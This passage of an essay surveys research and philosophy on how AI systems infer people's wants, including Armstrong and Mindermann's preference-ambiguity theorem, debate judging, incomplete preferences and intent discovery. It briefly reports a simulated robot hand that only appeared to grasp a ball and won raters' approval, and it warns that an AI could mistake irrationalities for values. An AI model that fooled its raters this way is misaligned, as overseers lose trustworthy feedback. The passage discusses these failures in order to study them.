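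A model could predict a person's choices more accurately than she repeats them, even if she has no settled want for it to discover. If she picks the restrained draft 80% of the time and the emotional one 20% of the time, at random, her choices on two occasions will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts "restrained" will be right 80% of the time.

*PRISM-X* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems' own replies. Each participant typed a prompt and saw replies from four models, one of which the researchers had fine-tuned on that participant's preferences from an earlier study. Her new ratings serve as the answer key for checking the personalised model, which had her earlier preferences as evidence. If she rates that model poorly, the training may have failed to capture what she liked, or she may like something different now.

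### Debates without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used no answer key. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four language models for their positions several times, then rephrased the questions and asked again. They dropped any question on which a model's position changed with the wording, which left 145. The models then debated these in pairs, with a fifth model as the judge. The questions concern morality and public affairs rather than what one overseer wants, but they raise the same problem of how to score a judgement when nobody has the right answer.

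Carro and colleagues could count wins but acknowledge that they could not measure the judge's accuracy. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had given as their own. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. It also tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of which models were debating, with average agreement between 78% and 86% depending on the format.

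Carro and colleagues take the first of these results as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That conclusion is doubtful, because a "lie" here is an argument against the model's own stated position, and the experiment doesn't establish that the position was correct. The debaters and the judge may simply have had similar leanings, in which case a model defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too. The judge's consistency fits this explanation, and they also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

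This design can test whether a verdict stays the same when the circumstances change, without assuming that the question has a true answer. The second speaker's advantage is evidence that the verdict sometimes changes. An experimenter could run the same test on the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali by holding the debate twice and reversing the order of the speakers. If she chose Alaska once and Bali once, each debate would still have a winner, and a developer using debate for training would reward both winners.

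## Would complete knowledge of a person's behaviour settle what they want?

The experiments in the previous section gave AI systems only a little evidence about each person, such as a two-hour interview or answers to some multiple-choice questions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) imagined an AI with complete information about what a person would do in every situation. They argued that it still could not work out what the person wants without further assumptions.

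Consider a man who eats cake every night. Here are four accounts of him, which call for quite different kinds of help.

| What he wants | How he acts on it | What would help him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cake | Rationally | A steady supply of cake |
| To avoid cake | He does the reverse of what he wants | Keeping cake away from him |
| Nothing | By rote | Nothing in particular |
| Health | He is weak-willed | Support in resisting cake |

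All four explanations predict that he will eat cake tonight. Most people would dismiss the idea that he does the reverse of what he wants, and probably the idea that he wants nothing. They would then try to find out whether he enjoys his habit or struggles with it. The puzzle is how anyone, human or AI, narrows the choice to those last two when all four predict the same behaviour.

### Wants and planning

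This question arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI watches what people do and infers a reward function that would explain it. Researchers usually assume that people choose the best available action, or that they mostly choose good ones and slip at random. But people also repeat the same mistakes. If a man wants to be healthy but gives in and eats cake every night, an AI that treats his lapses as random slips will soon conclude that he prefers to eat it.

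To allow for every kind of mistake, Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two components. One is a reward function, R, which here scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. The other is a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The planner includes the person's intelligence, habits, biases and weakness of will. A planner and reward function are compatible with the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

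The AI in their model knows π perfectly. It knows what the man would do if his doctor frightened him, if cake cost £50 a slice, or if a friend offered to lock the fridge, so watching him for longer would teach it nothing.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R. The man could want cake, health or anything else, and some planner would still have him eating cake every night.

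Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward function is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. If the man lives in a town that sells only cake, his choices there don't show whether he prefers fruit, but an experimenter can offer him some. No experiment can remove the ambiguity between wants and planning, because the AI already knows how every experiment would turn out.

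This ignorance can be costly. The regret of a policy is the gap between the value it achieves, by the person's own reward function, and the best value that any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy π the AI follows, there is some reward function for which

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret possible for any policy and any R).

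Suppose the AI makes a single decision, whether to serve cake. The man values one outcome at 1 and the other at −1, and the AI has no idea which. If it chooses wrongly, it gets −1 when it could have had 1, a regret of 2, which is the largest possible. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0, so its expected regret is 1 whichever outcome he prefers. This is the lowest expected regret the AI can guarantee, and it is half the maximum.

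The theorem limits what can be guaranteed and doesn't predict how well people will guess in practice. Someone who believes that people rarely eat what they hate can do much better than a coin flip, but the theorem excludes such beliefs by design.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

The result so far may look like a trick, since a planner that ignores all wants is absurd. Scientists face a similar problem when infinitely many curves fit their data, and they handle it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, that he first thought simplicity might help here too. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

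Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any person perfectly and tell us nothing useful about them:

- **He wants whatever he does.** The reward function gives 1 to the action he takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **He wants the reverse of whatever he does.** The reward function gives −1 to the action he takes and 0 to every other action, and an anti-greedy planner picks the lowest.
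- **He wants nothing.** The reward function gives 0 to everything, and an indifferent planner produces π regardless.

Because the pair covers his whole life, "he wants whatever he does" implies that he wanted to drop his keys down a drain and miss his train, even though it sounds like common sense when applied to cake alone.

These pairs are also very simple. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function reproduces π, so no pair can have a much shorter program than π itself. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so its program is close to the minimum length. An AI that preferred simple explanations would rank all three near the top.

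Every sensible account also has a reversed counterpart. The reward function −R is R with all its signs reversed, and the planner −p reverses the signs of whatever it receives, then plans as p would. If p and R are compatible with the man's behaviour, so are −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel out. If he in fact wants health and is weak-willed, an account on which he wants to ruin his health but plans as if he wanted the opposite fits just as well and is about as simple.

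Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other ways of measuring simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three pairs above, but it allows hybrids that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

How simple something is depends on the programming language used to describe it. A language could use the single character "0" to stand for the man's true wants and true planner, and require enormous programs for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can reverse a sign or find the largest of several numbers. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem. This restricts the theorem but is of little use to an overseer, because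 she would already have to know the man's true wants to choose a language in which they have the shortest description.

A more serious gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument also needs this, but they offer only reasons and a conjecture. They point out that a sensible account must specify the strength of every bias, including how it varies from case to case. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

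A critic can reply that this shows only that the sensible account is complex. The man's policy is complex too, since a human brain produces it, and the shortest program for it may work by representing his wants and how he acts on them. Nobody has ruled this out, and if it is true, the degenerate accounts would have to contain the sensible one and would be slightly longer.

The reply is much weaker against the account with reversed signs, which is at most a few symbols longer. Physicists could also add two cancelling minus signs to any theory, and they can ignore the altered version because it makes the same predictions and nothing else depends on the choice. But an AI that served the man would do opposite things depending on which account it adopted.

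### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's wants or planner that observation alone cannot supply. Examples are "people usually do what they want" and "eating what you have sworn off is a lapse". Such assumptions are part of a standard of interpretation because they determine which facts about the man count as evidence of his wants.

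They regard the result as an instance of Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is slightly misleading, since what the man ought to want is a separate question from what he does want. But calling him weak-willed treats some of his actions as mistakes, so the AI needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI trained on behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. An AI that made this mistake about a struggling dieter would help him overeat.

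### Missing evidence or a missing fact?

The theorem shows that a person's behaviour does not settle what they want, but there could still be a fact about what they want if something besides behaviour fixes it. Armstrong's writing contains both the view that there is such a fact and the view that there isn't. His paper with Mindermann refers to "the true decomposition" of a person's behaviour, as though there were one that the AI cannot identify. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* opens by claiming that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality.

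Two of his examples help to separate these views. In *Poker example*, Alice is playing against Bob. Bob can beat her strong cards only with an improbable hand, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which is consistent with two explanations. She may want money and be going by the odds. Or she may want Bob, have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand, and hope that losing to him will put him in a good mood.

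Suppose Alice is a computer program. Armstrong and Mindermann give two versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. Someone who read the code could tell which version was running, so there is a fact about what she wants that her move does not reveal.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the other example, a machine that keeps pressing button 0. If an outsider presses a switch, the machine changes to button 1, and a second press changes it back. Perhaps the machine wants to press button 0 and the switch overrides its wants, or it wants to press button 1 and the switch frees it to do so, or the switch changes what it wants. We already have the whole program, so there is nothing further to look up. One commenter thinks the question doesn't apply, and asks what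 a retractable pen wants when somebody clicks it. On either view, more evidence would not produce a single true answer.

Are people more like the poker program or the button machine? W. V. Quine raised a similar question about language. Suppose a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", since anyone who sees one sees the other. Quine argued that a linguist could write rival translation manuals that fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that this means there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

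The existence of rival translation manuals parallels Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Quine went further and argued that no manual is the correct one, because we learn language from other people's observable behaviour, so meaning can't consist in anything hidden. That reason is weaker for wants, since a hungry baby wants milk before anybody has taught it a word.

Donald Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but thought it was mostly harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. He used principles of charity to limit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists two, coherence and correspondence. Roughly, they require an interpreter to assume that a speaker is largely consistent and largely right about the world. Doubling every number in a reward function is harmless in the same way as changing temperature scales, but reversing all the signs is harmful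 because it reverses which outcomes are preferred.

Lewis (1974) gave his ideal interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including, beyond his behaviour, his history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The interpreter should credit Karl with the wants we would have in his place, and with wants that make sense of what he does. These principles rule out the interpretation that the cake-eater wants to avoid cake and does the reverse of what he wants. They do less to decide whether he enjoys his habit or struggles with it. Most of us in his place would want both cake and health, and these wants make sense of both the empty plates and the diet books.

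Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had framed the problem too individualistically. Unless Karl is a unique being, facts about others of his kind matter too. This counts against the reversed account, which would make the man unlike everyone we know.

Lewis treats such principles as part of a general theory of persons. If that theory also gives words like "want" their meaning, then saying "he wants to avoid cake and does the reverse" misuses the word rather than offering a rival hypothesis. This is probably the best defence of the reduction claim against Armstrong and Mindermann, and it rules out the degenerate accounts. But the ordinary meaning of "want" may not be precise enough to settle harder cases. If a man enjoys every slice of cake at night and regrets it every morning, there may be no further fact about whether he wants the cake.

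### Do people already share the assumptions?

To find out what Alice wants in the poker example, we could watch her in other situations, such as when Bob flirts with her, when she talks to her closest friends, or when she glimpses his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that this would work if Alice is human, but only because we already assume a great deal about humans. A possible Alice could want Bob and yet act, in every situation, exactly like a woman who wants money. We overlook her because she does not fit our model of a human being.

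People's models of each other are very similar. For example, people usually agree about who is angry, and they agree that being drunk impairs judgement. Armstrong therefore proposes that an AI should extract the assumptions people already make, so that nobody has to derive them from first principles. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

A critic in the comments objects that these assumptions are in people's heads too, so extracting them is no easier than extracting wants. Armstrong concedes the difficulty but does not think the task is impossible. He also sees an advantage in extracting the assumptions, because an AI could use them to interpret anyone, whereas learning one person's wants does not reveal anyone else's.

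Another of the critic's objections bears more directly on whether wants are facts. He would reject an AI that acted as if someone had a certain want merely because his own current model implied it, since he might have bad information or be thinking badly. Armstrong replies by asking what it means to say that someone "actually" has other values, and he argues that the shared assumptions are part of the definition of human values. This is hard to accept in full, because the cake-eater's whole family may agree that he loves his cake and all be wrong. The shared assumptions seem to be a good guide to wants, but people can draw false conclusions from them.

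People only roughly share the assumptions they use to infer wants from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An AI that learned from both groups would handle ordinary cases well, but where the groups disagreed, it would have to favour one or report the disagreement.

### Words and brain data

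The man could tell the AI that he wishes he could stop. But to an AI with no assumptions, speech is just more behaviour, and a man who loves cake and wants his doctor's approval might say the same words. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. The same problem applies to every psychology book and novel, because an AI could predict their text without learning what counts as a want.

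In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as a case of bias, and the AI learns enough from them to understand the rest of human literature as we do. In his pessimistic scenario, wants, beliefs and biases are so entangled that the AI goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories are badly defined. Language models have since made the optimistic scenario look more plausible for everyday wants. A chatbot told that a man eats cake every night is unlikely to infer that he is trying to avoid it. It is less clear that the same training would settle cases on which human readers disagree.

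In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both reflect what people want, but different biases affect each, so differences between the two may expose the biases. If the man eats cake and disapproves of eating it, the eating may be the lapse. Or he may have absorbed his family's disapproval, and his appetite may be the better guide to what he wants. Martin accepts that the AI would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, though perhaps less of it.

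Brain data is more promising, because it goes beyond behaviour and so the theorem does not apply to it. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong suggests that brain scans can show, to some extent, how the brain handles particular concepts, much as reading the code distinguished the two poker programs. But the poker code was easy to read because its variables had names such as "card estimate", which we took at face value, and brains have no such labels.

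Armstrong develops this point in a second post, *Learning human preferences*, by distinguishing knowledge of an algorithm from knowledge of what its parts are for. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" on a complete diagram of an agent without changing any of its connections. Rules such as "preferences change more slowly than beliefs" help to assign the labels, but each rule adds an assumption about what a preference is. One commenter wonders whether any part of the system has to correspond to preferences, since they may be something that onlookers calculate from many parts at once.

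The critic of the Alice post adds that a brain contains models of other people. If the man knows that his wife wants a holiday, an AI scanning his brain must not mistake her want for his.

Better neuroscience could overcome some of these difficulties. Suppose it revealed that a craving and a resolution to stop are both active whenever he opens the fridge. The AI would then know far more about him than his behaviour could show, and could rule out that he eats by rote. But it would still need a reason to count either the craving or the resolution as what he wants.

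### Interpreting a rater's mistakes

When an overseer's feedback misleads an AI, the cause is often that she is mistaken about what happened, rather than an odd relation between her wants and her actions. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to correct for such mistakes. In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the raters approved. An AI that accounted for a rater's belief that the hand was holding the ball could infer that she likes grasping, not hands in front of balls.

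Lang and Forré describe each outcome by its features. A person's wants are represented by the value she places on each feature, and the worth of an outcome is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Her feedback is the same sum, but calculated from the features she believes are present. If the AI knows her beliefs, it can infer her wants from her feedback.

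Sometimes a person's behaviour only partly settles what they want. Suppose a rater marks computer programs and cares about both correctness and tidiness. She believes that every tidy program is correct and every untidy one is wrong, so her marks show only how much she values the two together. They would be the same whether she gave 10 points for correctness and 0 for tidiness, the reverse, or 5 for each. An AI that guessed this split wrongly could write tidy programs full of bugs. If she sees one program that she believes is tidy but wrong, her mark for it will show how much she values each feature.

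Lang and Forré prove a general result about what a rater's feedback leaves ambiguous about her values. This ambiguity consists of the changes to her values that would leave all her feedback the same but alter the true worth of some outcome. It disappears if the combinations of features she believes she has seen are varied enough that adding and subtracting them can produce every combination that can really occur. An overseer could use this result to choose which examples to show a rater.

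The result depends on knowing a lot about the rater. Lang and Forré first assume that the AI knows which features matter to her, how strongly each outcome has them, and what she believes about each observation. They admit that nobody could specify this exactly, and propose using large AI models to build a description broad enough to include the true one. They also assume that she rewards what she believes to be good. A rater who wanted the opposite and marked down everything she liked could give exactly the same marks, so their method relies on a normative assumption, though a reasonable one.

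The method also assumes that one fixed function encodes what the rater cares about. Charlie Steiner rejects this assumption in *Goodhart*, the last post in a series on how AI might learn human values. He argues that humans are physical systems, and that inferring preferences from a physical system requires choosing a way to model it. Even the exact state of his own brain might support different conclusions about what he wants. Steiner does not think an AI should assign each conclusion a probability of being the true one, because several may be acceptable descriptions of the same person.

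Steiner moves quickly from saying that wants are hard to infer to saying that there is no single set of them. Even if two models fit everything in the man's brain, there may still be a best way to interpret him, as Lewis thought. The poker program shows that two stories can fit an agent's behaviour while only one is true of the agent. Steiner's argument is stronger when every physical fact is known and careful interpreters still differ, as they do about the button machine. People probably resemble both the program and the machine. Any acceptable model of the cake-eater will imply that he does not want to be poisoned, but some may count his craving as a want and others as an interference with his wants.

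Steiner proposes that an AI should learn how people want to be modelled, and he accepts that this is circular. The man may regard his craving as part of himself or as something that happens to him, and it seems right to give his view some weight. But his view is another fact about him that the AI has to interpret, and it may change after dinner.

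## What if the person has not made up their mind?

The man who eats cake every night has strong feelings about cake, and the difficulty was deciding which of them to count as what he wants. Other people have not yet formed a preference. Someone with two good job offers may think hard about both and still not prefer either. The essay writer may have no view about tone until she reads a draft she dislikes. If an overseer asks what such a person wants, there may not be an answer yet.

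### A small pay rise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose she prefers neither. She may like them equally, and we can test this by offering her the legal career with slightly higher pay, which she prefers to the original legal career. If she liked law and music equally before, she should now prefer law. But many people in her position would still prefer neither, which would mean they did not like the two careers equally.

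Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument, but the idea is older. In 1958 Duncan Luce published a version about preferences, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. Later philosophers have mostly used it to ask which of two things is better. Their conclusions should be applied to wants with some care, because a person can prefer the worse option.

As a test of what someone wants, it needs three answers:

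1. She prefers neither law nor music.
2. She prefers better-paid law to law.
3. She does not prefer better-paid law to music.

The second answer shows that the rise is large enough for her to care about. If the rise were a penny a year, she might ignore it, and the third answer would then mean nothing.

Anyone who gives all three answers has incomplete preferences. No single reward function can represent them, because a reward function gives each option one number. If law and music have the same number, better-paid law must have a higher number than music, which contradicts her third answer. If law and music have different numbers, she prefers one of them, which contradicts her first.

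### Weights that must all agree

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes a way to represent a person who has not made up her mind, based on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. It uses several functions instead of one, each an acceptable way for her to trade one good thing against another. She prefers one option to another only if every function scores it higher. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the functions to somewhat conflicting jurors in her head.

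Suppose she cares only about pay and enjoyment, and would accept any weight on pay from 40% to 60%. The two extremes are enough to show what happens.

| Career | Pay | Enjoyment | Score if pay counts for 60% | Score if pay counts for 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law, small rise | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Law, large rise | 11 | 4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

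Law scores higher in one column and music in the other, so she prefers neither. The small rise increases law's score in both columns, but music still scores higher in the last one. Once the pay score for law passes 10, law scores higher in both columns and she prefers it. A single function with equal weights would have given both careers 6, then wrongly ranked law above music after the small rise.

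The separate columns show that she prefers the same job with more money. A single range of scores for each career would not show this, because law would run from 5.6 to 6.4 and law with the small rise from 6.0 to 7.0, and these ranges overlap. *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that ranges cannot represent one kind of hard comparison, which Chang calls parity.

### Why might she not rank them?

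The table describes her preferences without explaining them. The most ordinary explanation is that she has a ranking and doesn't know it. In that case, one set of weights is hers, and a year in each job might reveal which, so what she wants is merely underdetermined by the evidence so far.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's case against this. Someone is choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and all that matters is how tasty each is to her. After trying both, she may find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. She knows how they taste, so there seems to be nothing left for her to find out.

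This is persuasive about desserts but less so about careers, since nobody can try out thirty years as a clarinettist before choosing. Wang relies on an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student in wartime France had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who needed him. Wang thinks the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what would follow from each option. That is plausible, though a defender of the ignorance view can answer that the student still doesn't know which matters more to him.

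Perhaps, then, he has no ranking to discover. One version of this view is that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, thinks this goes too far. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but they work in such different fields that calling them equally creative seems wrong too. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to somebody plainly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. She argues that one small step of a single kind cannot make the difference between comparable and incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. She calls their relation being "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

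Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument resembles the one that no man can become bald because pulling out one hair never makes a man bald. Even if every step looks harmless, a chain of them can lead from a truth to a falsehood.

If Chang is right, though, undecided people whose existing reasons do not favour either option can commit themselves to one, and the commitment gives them a new reason to choose it. The lawyer's want would begin with her commitment, so someone who studied her beforehand could not have found it.

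John Broome instead explains such cases as vagueness. His example in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997) is a choice between an adventurous career and a secure one whose income we can vary. The secure career is better if its income is very high, and worse if its income is very low. In between, there may be a range of incomes with no determinate answer. Either it is false throughout this range that one career is better than the other, or it is neither true nor false.

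To choose between these possibilities, Broome uses what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He illustrates this with a committee that must name a Canberra suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is, the committee should plainly choose Exe.

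Now suppose it is false throughout the middle range that either career is better. At an income near the top edge, it is then false that the adventurous career is better. If it is not false that the secure career is better, the collapsing principle implies that the secure career is better. So there can be no borderline incomes, and there must be an exact salary at which the smallest rise would make the secure career better. This is hard to believe, and it leads Broome to the other possibility, that the whole range is borderline, like the cases of men who are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

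The argument depends mostly on the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many attempted counterexamples to it. In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome offers two arguments for the same view but says neither is conclusive. Chang denies that the hardest cases are borderline uses of a vague word. One reason to agree with her is that it would seem wrong for Sartre's student to decide by tossing a coin, though we would lose nothing by tossing one to decide whether to call a borderline bald man "bald".

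An overseer has little hope of settling this dispute by asking more questions. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness or rule out ignorance. Each explanation gives the columns of the table a different meaning. If she is ignorant of her own ranking, one column is correct and she doesn't know which. If "prefers" is vague, each column is one way of making the word precise, and she definitely prefers an option only if it ranks higher in all of them. Hájek and Rabinowicz treat each column as a ranking she is permitted to adopt. She could give the same three answers about the pay rise in every case. The test can show that law and music are not equal to her, but not whether she has a hidden ranking.

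### What a forced choice hides

Much training data consists of choices between two options, often with no way to decline. Wang points out that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have no preference and pick at random, or may have had no preference at first and formed one by thinking it over, and the recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

An AI does damage when it draws further conclusions from the record of a person's choices. As Goodman notes, the standard theory of rational choice lets us infer a lot from a few choices. If Alice takes apple pie over lemon sorbet, and likes pie better with cream, the theory predicts that she will tend to choose pie with cream over sorbet. But if pie and sorbet are on a par for her, the prediction has no basis.

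A common way of learning from choices makes this worse. It gives each option a score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how likely a person is to choose the higher one. Suppose a woman who is forced to choose picks law and music equally often, but almost always picks better-paid law over law. Law and music then get equal scores, and better-paid law scores far above both. A model trained on these two comparisons will predict that she almost always prefers better-paid law to music, when she is still torn between them.

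Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could use a box marked "incommensurable", because they would have to distinguish having no ranking from being unsure or not caring. This seems right, but the small-improvement test separates equal options from unranked ones without requiring respondents to understand the concept. They need only a "no preference" button and three ordinary comparisons, though a developer would normally ask for just one.

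Similar problems arise when an AI makes the choice. Software that plans a self-driving car's path typically combines safety, comfort, progress and other goals into one weighted score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang observes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. It would keep both three apples and four oranges and one apple and seven oranges, whether the person liked them equally, could not rank them or clearly preferred one. So you can't tell from the list of remaining options which choices are hard for her.

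Wang suggests building an AI with several reward functions and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. This design applies the idea in the table above, and Wang has not tested it. Someone would also have to decide which functions to include. A range of 30% to 70% would make more choices count as hard than a range of 40% to 60%, and the person may have no exact range in mind.

### Wants that form in the exchange

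The would-be lawyer at least knows her options, but the essay writer has to see drafts before she can say anything useful about tone. Kim and colleagues, who devised the essay writer example, call such cases intent discovery and built a simulated user to train AI systems for them.

The simulated user's wants form a tree, from vague to specific. The writer starts with "a unique tone". The next want down is "personal but composed", and the one below that is "personally revealing but emotionally restrained". She can discover a want only after discovering the one above it, and she can request only what she has discovered, so she can't yet answer "What type of unique tone do you want?" She discovers the next want when a draft happens to satisfy it or when the AI names it and asks about it. Seeing enough related options that don't quite fit can also move a want from undiscovered to "emerging",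 when she can only hint at it, and then to discovered.

During training, the AI earns one point for each newly discovered want and loses up to one point for a long reply. Kim and colleagues trained two small models this way, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations about stories, articles and drawings. They scored each model on the share of wants it uncovered, excluding wants that all the models found or none did.

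On creative writing, Qwen scored 35.2% without help, 39.0% when simply told to help users discover what they wanted, and 45.2% after the full training. The same instruction made Llama worse because Llama mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, whereas Qwen offered concrete options. On drawings, Llama's score fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Training did not improve Llama's score on articles, where the best trained version scored 49.0% and the original model scored 49.1%.

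These results show that a model can learn to offer options when open questions fail. They are weaker evidence that open questions fail with people, because the simulated user was designed to be unable to answer them.

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people each write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. The interaction was rated at least 8 out of 10 by 84% of those who used the trained model, 80% of those who used the original and 72% of those who used the version that had only been given instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so only one more person gave a high rating to the trained model than to the original. People did give the trained model high ratings earlier in the conversation, and they spent no longer with it.

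Some participants said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". They may have had a want that the model guessed, or they may have liked a suggestion and felt afterwards that they had already been thinking it. Kim and colleagues' simulated users never go back on a want, so the team checked how often people do. They found a real reversal in only 4 of the 75 conversations. This supports their assumption that wants become steadily more specific, but it doesn't show that the wants were there at the start, because someone who builds up a want step by step may also have no reason to reverse it.

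The same ambiguity arises in *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026), a study of sessions with eight heavy chatbot users. Many of them could not say what they wanted until the session prompted them to reflect. The paper describes this as a lack of vocabulary, but reflection could also have produced the wants they then expressed.

The simulation cannot help settle this question, because it contains only wants that already exist. Kim and colleagues made each tree from a finished work, such as a story. A language model listed the requirements that the work satisfied, then made them vaguer level by level. The most specific wants therefore describe something that somebody has already written, much like the website documents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If the original essay was restrained, no comic draft, however good, can make the simulated writer want a comic essay.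 Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model "discovery rather than construction", and that an AI would have more influence over the wants of people who construct them as they go.

### How designers treat an unfinished request

In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers describing interactive systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They asked what each system's design assumes about its user. They found three different assumptions about users whose requests leave something open.

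| Assumption about the user | Example | Typical response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reasonable choice will do | She asks for a sound to be added to an audio scene, but not how loud | Use a default and let her change it |
| She has an answer but hasn't conveyed it | A parent knows what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but can't state the criteria | Propose an interpretation for her to correct, or accept examples |
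| She has no answer yet but is not indifferent | A designer arranges sketches to find out what she is after | Offer candidates and build on the ones she picks |

A follow-up question may look the same in all three situations, but what counts as a good answer differs. The parent can be misunderstood, because she already has a standard for mischief. The designer works out her standard as she accepts some proposals and rejects others. Ram and colleagues write of her choice from a set of candidates: "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent."

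That claim is stronger than their evidence. They classified published descriptions of systems, and they acknowledge that such descriptions do not reveal users' states of mind. Testing the claim would require showing different candidates to similar users and comparing what those users ended up wanting. The review does show that designers often build for people who have not made up their minds. The first and third assumptions in the table account for much of the collection, though Ram and colleagues selected open-ended creative tasks, where undecided users are likely to be common.

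They also found that almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative want from a firm one. The philosopher Michael Bratman drew a related distinction between a desire, which is one influence to weigh against others, and an intention, which settles what a person will do and resists reconsideration. When the essay writer says "maybe a unique tone?", she is trying out an idea. Most of the systems in the review would treat it as a firm instruction, and a rater who checked the result against her words would make the same mistake.

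### Deciding and reporting

The philosopher Richard Moran argues that a person who says what she wants is often making up her mind, although the word "discovery" suggests that she is describing something she has found there. His *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question we can ask about our own minds. We answer a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state that already exists, and we answer a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up our minds.

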